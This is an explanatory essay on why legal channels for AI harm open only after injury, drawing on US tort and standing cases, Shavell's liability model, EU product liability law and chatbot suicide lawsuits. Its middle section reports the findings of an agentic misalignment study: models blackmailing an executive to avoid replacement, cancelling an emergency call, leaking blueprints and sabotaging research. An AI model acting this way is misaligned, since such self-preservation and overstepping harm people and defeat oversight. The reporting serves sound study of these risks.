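# Legal and regulatory channels that open only when AI causes identifiable harm

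## What does it mean for a legal channel to open only after harm?

Two kinds of legal rule deal with harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Ex post liability* is legal responsibility that courts impose after harm occurs, usually by ordering whoever was at fault to pay the injured person. *Ex ante regulation* imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or licensing. For the most capable models, American law still relies mainly on liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the existing ex ante rules "anemic" and expects tort law to govern the field until that changes. A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The injury requirement matters a great deal because many of the best-known findings about dangerous AI behaviour come from experiments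 that injured nobody.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model access to a fictional company's email, and the model threatened to expose an executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. That August the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him.

The blackmail experiment was a *staged demonstration*, in which a model misbehaved in a scenario that researchers had built and harmed no real person or property. The death in the Raine complaint was, if the allegations are true, a *real mishap*, meaning an event in which an AI system affects a person, organisation or system outside an experiment. Real mishaps have led to lawsuits, settlements and new statutes, but staged demonstrations seldom have.

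The obvious explanation is that people care about a dead teenager and not about a fictional executive in a demonstration. Another is that courts and agencies may have no procedure that a demonstration could start, however alarmed the public is. This legal explanation can be tested by checking whether demonstrations have little effect where a procedure requires a victim and considerably more where it does not.

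### Three meanings of "needs harm"

A legal channel that "needs harm" might require an injury that somebody has already suffered, a defect that has not yet hurt anyone, or an injury that is likely to come. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, involves all three. According to the opinion, as reproduced on FindLaw, the credit reporting agency TransUnion sold businesses a service that checked their customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so thousands of law-abiding people came up as potential matches. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, could not buy a Nissan in his own name because the salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the period at issue, TransUnion sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them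 to other businesses and kept the other 6,332 files inside the company.

The Court let the 1,853 seek damages over the faulty procedures but held that the 6,332 lacked *standing*, the stake a party must have in a dispute before a court will hear it. In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete and personal injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant likely caused and a ruling would likely redress. Congress cannot waive this requirement. The opinion gives the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of federal law. The neighbour can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if a statute purports to let her, because the pollution did not harm her. For damages, then, "needs harm" means that the plaintiff has already been injured.

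The 6,332 internal files were defective but had caused no injury. Anyone with access to TransUnion's records could have proved that the alerts were unreliable, but that proof would not have supported a suit for damages. A *recall*, by contrast, is the duty to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it, including by software update. A carmaker owes that duty for brakes that could fail, even if none have failed yet.

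The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might send out their files in the future. The Court answered that a risk of future harm can support an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something, if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but that the risk alone cannot support damages. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, recounts Justice Kavanaugh's example of a person who drives home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. If the reckless driver never hits her, she cannot claim damages, even though the risk was real.

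Four of the nine justices dissented in *TransUnion*, and the ruling binds only federal courts. State courts, including the California court where the Raine estate sued, follow their own standing rules. Those rules do little to help a tort plaintiff without an injury, because injury is part of the tort. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an injured plaintiff must also show the right sort of causal chain between the defendant's conduct and her injury.

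### The channels

A *harm-triggered channel* is a legal procedure that can start only after someone has been injured or a concrete defect has come to light. In the United States, the main channels for people and officials to act on AI harm differ in who may use them and what they must show.

| Channel | Who may start it | What they must show | Kind of harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages suit for negligence | An injured person, or the estate or family of someone who died | An injury, and that the defendant's lack of reasonable care caused it | Injury already suffered |
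| Product liability suit | An injured person, or the estate or family | A defect in the product, and an injury that the defect caused | Injury already suffered, plus a defect |
| Consumer-protection case | The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general; consumers under some state laws | An unfair or deceptive practice | Likely injury can be enough for unfairness; for deception, a misleading claim that matters to consumers |
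| Recall | The manufacturer, or the safety agency for that type of product | A safety defect | A defect, with or without injury |
| Injunction | A person under threat, or an agency with statutory power to ask | In federal court, an imminent and substantial risk | Likely future injury |
| Statutory reporting | The developer, which must notify an authority | An event of a kind that the statute lists | Depends on the statute |

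The defect in a product liability case is often a *design defect*, a flaw in how a product was conceived that makes it unreasonably dangerous. US consumer-protection statutes forbid *unfair or deceptive practices*, with separate tests for unfairness and deception. An *attorney general* is a US state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies in the state's name.

Only the two kinds of damages suit strictly require that someone has already been hurt. They are also the channels private people can most easily use without waiting for an official to act, which may be why they dominate discussion of AI and the law.

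Even a real injury does not guarantee a case. Ramakrishnan describes a "remedial black hole" in which a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, the agent defrauds a customer, and the customer has no claim against the developer under existing negligence law, because the duty of care covers purely financial and emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. Product liability might fill part of the gap, but no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. So courts won't hear cases about some mishaps, just as they won't hear cases about demonstrations.

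### Why the law often waits

Economists of law have studied when it makes sense for the law to act only after an accident. The standard account is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell compared a system in which injurers pay for the harm they cause with one in which an authority sets safety rules in advance. He found that the choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

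The case for waiting until harm occurs is strongest for everyday accidents. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and damages his neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that tree, the man can probably pay for the garage, and it is clear who broke it. Liability is also cheap in one respect, since its administrative costs arise only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. But those costs are high when they do arise. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, reports estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

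Liability can still affect behavior before an accident, even though a court case has to wait for a victim. The man with the tree may call a professional because he fears the bill. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) treats tort liability as partly preventive because the threat of paying later gives companies a reason to avoid harm now. Shavell's model examines whether that incentive operates at full strength.

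Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A firm facing liability minimises something slightly different. It cannot pay out more than its assets, *y*, and it pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability *q*. Its problem is therefore to minimise:

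x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The two expressions agree only when a lawsuit is certain and the firm can afford the whole harm. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care. (This is the version with *strict liability*, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault. Under *negligence*, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.)

Regulation also falls short in the model because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is. It sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, regulation does better. In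 the first two cases, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard, $70 and $76 respectively, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

The shortfall is much larger for harms on the scale people fear from AI. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can buy one of three safety regimes or none. The results below come from putting his figures into Shavell's two expressions, assuming strict liability and a certain lawsuit.

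| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Care plus expected harm, for society | Care plus expected payout, for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | **$60 million** |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | **$400 million** | $205 million |

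The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the firm does best with the basic one, which leaves the risk of catastrophe ten times as high. A well-informed firm with no ill intent could still choose the basic regime, because others would bear $195 billion of the $200 billion loss. If the chance of a successful suit fell below one in five, the firm would do best by spending nothing. With more than $37.5 billion in assets, it would choose the comprehensive regime, even though $37.5 billion would pay for less than a fifth of the damage.

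Ramakrishnan uses these figures to argue for negligence over strict liability, since a careful firm can then hope to avoid paying compensation. The figures partly support him. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm spends $50 million and owes nothing more, which is better than $60 million. But compensation claims alone cannot make the $200 million comprehensive regime worthwhile, because the firm's total expected exposure with no precautions is $100 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that the problem stays severe under either rule.

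A $5 billion developer is small by current standards, and the richest companies could pay for a great deal of damage, but the same problem arises at a larger scale. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a firm worth less than a trillion dollars chooses between two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage and the other with a 1% chance of causing five trillion. Strict liability gives the firm no reason to prefer the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it.

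Shavell's other factors give a mixed picture for AI. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which normally favours liability, but Ramakrishnan points out that nobody yet understands some of the most severe risks well. Injurers may also escape suit easily. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login, and she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. On balance, Shavell's theory makes a fair case for waiting when the harm is a single, traceable injury that a company can afford to compensate, but a poor case when the harm is a catastrophe. Shavell put nuclear accidents and asbestos in the second group for much the same reasons. He also warned that his theory fits actual law only very roughly, because interest groups shape the law too, so it is a better guide to when waiting is sensible than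 to why a particular legislature chose to wait.

### Bodies that need no victim

Legislatures can act on a laboratory finding, a forecast or a hunch, and lawmakers don't need standing to introduce a bill. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 that became law.

Organisations that write technical standards can also act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Voluntary standards can later acquire legal force because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A laboratory result that is incorporated into a standard can therefore help an injured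 person win a case years after the experiment.

Company boards can act most directly, since they can delay or restrict a product because of an internal test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year describing how they plan to manage such risks. Testing what a model could help a person do differs from catching a model committing blackmail in a test, but neither involves a victim, and companies still acted on their results, roughly as the legal explanation predicts.

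The legislative record fits it less well. Ramakrishnan observes that lawmakers who have taken up AI liability have focused mostly on harms that models have allegedly already caused, such as suicides linked to chatbots. Rules of standing did not require lawmakers to start with those harms.

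## Why does a laboratory demonstration give nobody a claim for damages?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it mentioned in its safety documentation that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated office. Anthropic's full study, *Agentic misalignment*, came out that June and covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nobody could sue for damages over what the models did, although a person who did the same in a real office would be committing a serious crime.

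### The blackmail experiment

The researchers cast each model as "Alex", an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests. It learned from the company's emails that management was moving away from that goal, and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex later that day with a system with the opposite aims. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail him, but they closed off the alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach.

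The researchers ran each model through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 15%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When they explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs.

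These percentages do not estimate how often a customer would encounter blackmail, because the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. At the time, they knew of no such case in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is some evidence that the result was not just play-acting.

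According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, never resorting to blackmail. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the original problem largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at acting through software tools. The researchers first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, which cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, as did a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

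A model with a perfect score on one test can still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models from six developers through other simulations. Some secretly sabotaged a research project or helped a company founder hide a payment from investors who, like Kyle, were fictional.

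### Why the experiment fails as a lawsuit

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury. Each of these elements would be hard to prove in a claim based on the blackmail experiment.

Courts usually decide whether a defendant owed a duty by asking whether its conduct put other people at foreseeable risk. Kyle and his colleagues existed only as text in a prompt, so this experiment put nobody at risk and Anthropic could not have owed anyone that duty.

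Whether there was a breach of duty depends largely on which act the plaintiff calls careless. Testing a model's worst behaviour inside a simulation looks like what a careful developer would do. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against the release of Claude Opus 4 to customers, since Anthropic knew about the blackmail by then. A jury might decide that a published warning and the artificial setting made the release reasonable. It might instead find the release careless, but carelessness alone is not a tort.

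To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that she would not have been harmed if the defendant had taken proper care. If she has suffered no harm, she cannot show that the defendant's carelessness caused any.

Damages for negligence compensate a loss, and a laboratory demonstration causes none. Some older torts, such as trespass and battery, allow a token award without provable loss, but only if someone entered the plaintiff's land or touched her.

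Product liability is more favourable to a plaintiff because she need not prove carelessness. She must show that the defendant sold a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect injured her. Claude Opus 4 was on sale, so the first requirement depends on whether American courts treat software as a product, which is unsettled. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer, while others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. An email assistant that blackmails its user's colleagues could plausibly fail either test. A plaintiff could cite later Claude models as evidence of what a safer design might have been, but she would have to show that it was feasible when Anthropic sold Opus 4.

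The experiment could help establish part of a product liability claim, but the claim would still fail without an injury. If a legislature wanted to change that result, dropping the injury requirement from negligence would achieve little, because the experiment would still involve no one who was owed a duty. But a statute that let customers sue over a dangerous defect alone could make a demonstration on a commercial model legally useful, though in federal court each customer would still need a concrete harm of her own.

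### What changes when the executive is real

It is easier to see why the experiment injured nobody if we change its facts one at a time. Suppose a company gives a model access to its mailboxes, as in the experiment, but the executive is a real person.

| What happens to the executive | Negligence claim in the US | Product liability claim in the US |
|---|---|---|
| He receives a threat and is frightened | Usually none | Usually none |
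| He pays to keep the affair secret | Usually none | Usually none |
| He suffers a physical injury | Available, if he can prove duty, breach and causation | Available, if the court treats the software as a product and he can prove a defect |

**He receives a threat.** The executive now has a complaint, but his only harm is fear. American courts generally reject negligence claims for emotional distress alone. Under the "zone of danger" test, which many states use, a plaintiff can recover for distress if the defendant's carelessness caused a physical impact or put him at immediate risk of physical harm. Someone narrowly missed by a train may qualify, but an executive who receives an email about his affair does not. Many states also allow a claim for deliberately or recklessly causing severe distress, but that requires a culpable state of mind in a person or company, and a model is neither.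 The executive could ask a court to order the company to switch off the agent, but an injunction is a separate remedy from damages and has its own conditions.

A real executive in Kyle's position would have a somewhat stronger claim if the AI revealed his affair. In one run of the experiment, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.6 had written to Kyle's wife about it under the guise of an automated company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff. A real executive might then sue for invasion of privacy, although the usual rule requires disclosure to the public at large, and a message to one spouse would not meet it. A false statement could support a defamation claim, but a true one could not. Lynch and colleagues mention a real AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he had rejected its code. Unlike Kyle, the maintainer is a real person with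 a reputation that a court could protect, provided the attack contained falsehoods and he could show that some person or company was at fault.

Suppose the message demands $50,000 and the executive pays. His loss is a concrete harm even by the strict standards of the federal courts. A negligence claim against the developer would still usually fail, because the loss is *purely economic*, meaning that it does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts limit these claims partly because financial losses spread widely. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, every shop on the far side may lose a day's sales, and the total could be far out of proportion to the driver's mistake.

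Another reason for the limit is that people can often divide financial risks by contract. That does not help this executive much, because he has no contract with the developer. His employer has one, but it may well cap the developer's liability. Product liability law has a similar limit, since courts generally leave purely financial losses from a bad product to contract and consumer law. If the same model had caused him an equal loss by wrecking his car, he would have a much better claim against the developer. He can still sue whoever received the $50,000, if he can find them.

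Anthropic's researchers built a scenario in which an executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. They described the scenario as extremely contrived. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did.

If a real executive survived such an episode with brain damage, the main obstacle to a damages suit would disappear. In most states, workers' compensation would replace a negligence suit against his employer, so the developer would be the natural defendant. It could argue that it owed him no duty, or that the real cause was the employer's decision to let a chatbot cancel emergency calls. It could also argue that software is not a product, an issue that came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide. These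 are serious defences, but a court would have a claim to consider. If the executive won, he could recover his medical costs, lost wages and compensation for his terror, which he could not have recovered for the terror alone.

### Exposure without injury

The hardest cases involve people whom a defendant endangered but who have not fallen ill. These people are the closest analogy to the customers of a company whose model has failed a safety test. The leading US decision is the Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997).

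Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a commuter railroad, spent about an hour a day at work for three years removing insulation, which often covered him in asbestos dust. After an asbestos awareness class, he began to fear cancer. His check-ups found no disease, but one of his experts put his added risk of death from asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%, and another put it at 1% to 3%. Buckley sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for injuries caused by their employer's negligence. He sought compensation for his distress and for the cost of future check-ups.

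The railroad admitted negligence, and Buckley had an expert estimate of the danger, which is more than a plaintiff relying on a laboratory demonstration could expect to have. The justices still held that he could not recover for his distress unless and until he showed symptoms of a disease. Contact with a substance that might make him ill years later was not the kind of "physical impact" that the zone-of-danger test required.

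Justice Breyer gave practical reasons for the rule. Judges and juries would struggle to tell serious fears from trivial ones. Buckley, for example, had complained to supervisors about the asbestos, but he had also kept smoking and had turned down the chance to transfer to other work. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and paying all of them for their fear might leave less money for those who later developed cancer.

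Buckley replied that his exposure proved his distress was genuine just as well as a symptom would. Breyer called this argument important but answered that the common law sets categories of people who can recover, rather than examining such claims one by one, so that courts do not have to judge whether each plaintiff's fear is real. He thus conceded that the injury rule will turn away some deserving people. Better evidence of danger, which is what laboratory research produces, would therefore not have been enough to change the result.

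The claim for check-ups was a closer question. Courts in some states, including New Jersey, Utah and California, had allowed people without symptoms to recover the cost of *medical monitoring*, the extra tests that a doctor would recommend because of the exposure. This is a minority rule with limits. The New Jersey court, for example, recommended that future payments come from a court-supervised fund instead of a lump sum to plaintiffs. Buckley wanted ordinary damages of $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200 in all, while one group of asbestos manufacturers had paid an average of about $12,500 to settle the claims of people whom asbestos had injured. The majority refused to create an unlimited right to monitoring costs but left open whether a narrower version might be acceptable. Justices Ginsburg and Stevens dissented on this point.

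Medical monitoring is the nearest thing in American tort law to a claim based on danger alone. By analogy, a company that had used Claude Opus 4 to manage its email might sue for the cost of searching its records for threats. The analogy is weak, because monitoring cases involve a risk to someone's body, whereas the company's loss would be purely economic. Buckley's experts could also estimate his added risk of death, but nobody knows how a 96% blackmail rate in an artificial scenario translates into danger for an actual office. Kyle would have no claim under even the most generous monitoring rule, because he was never exposed to anything.

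In *TransUnion*, the case about false terrorist alerts in credit files, the justices applied similar reasoning to standing. According to the law firm Severson, they compared the harm with defamation, which has long required that a false statement reach a third party. That comparison explains why the 1,853 people whose files had been sent to third parties had standing to seek damages, while the 6,332 whose files had stayed inside the company did not.

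In the US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, all 8,185 class members also complained that the company had sent them badly formatted mailings. These claims failed for everyone except Ramirez, because the others had not shown that the format harmed them.

The decision was close, and the dissenters had a reasonable case. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* quotes Justice Thomas, who thought that the people with unsent files had also suffered harm and that the company's misconduct "has long merited legal redress". Justice Kagan objected that the majority was, for the first time, barring a class of plaintiffs whom Congress had specifically allowed to sue. If one more justice had agreed with them, Congress would have much more freedom to create damages claims for people whom a defective AI system had put at risk. Even then, the blackmail experiment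 would not have given anyone a claim, because it involved no real person in the position of the 6,332, who had false alerts about them in their files.

### The European comparison

European law has recently removed several of the obstacles that an American plaintiff faces, so it is a good test of how far the injury requirement alone prevents claims. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. According to a European Parliament summary, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products. Because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, a major update to an older model might bring it under the new rules.

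Software counts as a product under the Directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The claimant need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale when they assess this. A manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect, so a published warning about blackmail would not by itself make a dangerous model safe. The release of a better-behaved successor does not by itself prove that the earlier model was defective.

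Proof is also easier. A claimant with enough evidence to make her claim plausible can get a court order requiring the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

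None of them applies to the damage, which the claimant must still prove. The right to disclosure also depends on damage, because only someone claiming compensation for it can use that right. A journalist or safety researcher who suspects that a company's test results are worse than it admits cannot demand them under the Directive, but someone the product has injured may be able to.

The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, models leaked a military contractor's blueprints to a supposed rival. A real contractor in that position would have to rely on other law.

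For the threatened executive, the main difference from American law is that the Directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury. If the threat left him with a certified illness that affected his general health, he could have a claim even though nobody had touched him or put him in physical danger. Ordinary fright would not qualify. The exposure of his affair would not qualify either, because an infringement of privacy does not by itself trigger liability under the Directive, but he might have a claim under data protection law. If the model physically injured him, he could recover his material losses in full, and payment for pain and suffering where national law allows it.

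If he paid the $50,000 and suffered no other harm, he would be in the same position as in the United States, because the Directive excludes pure economic loss. That may be a large exception for AI agents that shop, trade or manage accounts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new liability for harm to people with JPMorgan's decision to make customers bear losses from an AI agent. A company that sells such an agent will be liable without fault if a defect in it injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money.

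The Directive also exempts a manufacturer that can prove it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This exemption could apply if an unreleased model hurt someone during a test. Jahangir reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing, before commercial release.

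In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault and causation in suits under national law, which can cover losses that the product rules exclude. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Reviving the 2022 text could help the executive who paid, depending on his country's law. It would not help anyone sue over the blackmail experiment, because it too dealt only with claims for damage that somebody had suffered.

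## What did lawsuits by injured users and bereaved families set in motion?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with AI versions of fictional characters. He exchanged declarations of love with one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces their last conversation from the court's opinion. In it, Sewell asked what the character would think if he could "come home right now", and the chatbot urged him to. He then killed himself. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

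### The ruling in *Garcia*

Character Technologies asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment rules out damages for harmful speech, as courts had held in suits over songs, films and video games, and that its app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not rule on what had caused Sewell's death.

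Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. One court had rejected a suit over the video game *Mortal Kombat*, which a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, because any harm came from the game's expressive content. Another had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product because the plaintiff complained of a defect in the app. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about ideas expressed within it. One alleged defect was that the chatbots were so lifelike that Sewell read too much into their messages.

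This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly a matter of design, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters a user or feeds his despair, because that design affects him almost entirely through words. Conway was a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so other courts, including Florida's own, can disagree with her.

The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that a language model's output is speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with most of its terms undisclosed. As a result, no higher court ruled on the issue, and other developers can raise the same defence.

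Developers may also rely on the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being held liable as publishers of other people's content. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a death in a shooting at Florida State University, and she tried to rebut this defence in her complaint before OpenAI had raised it. The defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network because a chatbot composes its own replies.

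The part of the ruling about Google may be the most useful to later plaintiffs. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for the app, and Conway allowed a claim against it as the maker of a defective component. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim relied on alleged internal reports about the dangers of LaMDA, the Google model Garcia said the app was based on. After Sewell's death, those reports helped Garcia argue that Google had known the product was dangerous.

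### When the defendant runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts above $50 million and mentions only development costs as the cause. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the business was also expensive to run, and neither account shows how much each factor mattered.

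The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", in the words of its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, people with older claims generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the new owner. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and its models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million. Both deals still needed the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

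The two bids together total roughly $50 million, and the company owes at least that much. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, so a family that sued now could win a large award but collect little of it unless the company had insurance. This is Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay, and it arose here after individual deaths, on a far smaller scale than the catastrophes in Ramakrishnan's examples. Conway's ruling on Google matters for the same reason, since a plaintiff who can sue a component supplier has a second defendant, and Google has plenty of money.

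Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. They pointed out that the company held private conversations about users' mental health, including children's, and warned that a buyer could reverse its voluntary limits on minors' use. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the states' involvement to the original wrongful death suit in 2024, after which several states began investigating the company and identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law.

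The notice was not binding by itself. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general wanted. By December the company was promising not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. The attorneys general may well have brought that about, though a buyer might also have preferred not to acquire the accounts most likely to lead to lawsuits.

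### *Raine* and the California cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court that August. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the suit alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions for suicide. The parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence, design defect, failure to warn and deceptive business practices.

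In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it.

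This is a serious defence, because the parents have to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken proper care or designed its product better. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state. But a jury could take the 100 referrals as evidence either that the safeguards worked or that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected a boy in danger and let the conversations continue.

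On 6 November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four concern suicides. In the other three, survivors say ChatGPT drew them into harmful delusions. The legal theories are much the same as the Raines', but the survivors' claims may be harder to win because their injuries are mainly psychological.

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one court handle *Raine*, the November suits and several others together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them all until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI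 Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of them by then, and no trial date seems to be public. The Raines' allegations remain unproven more than a year after they sued.

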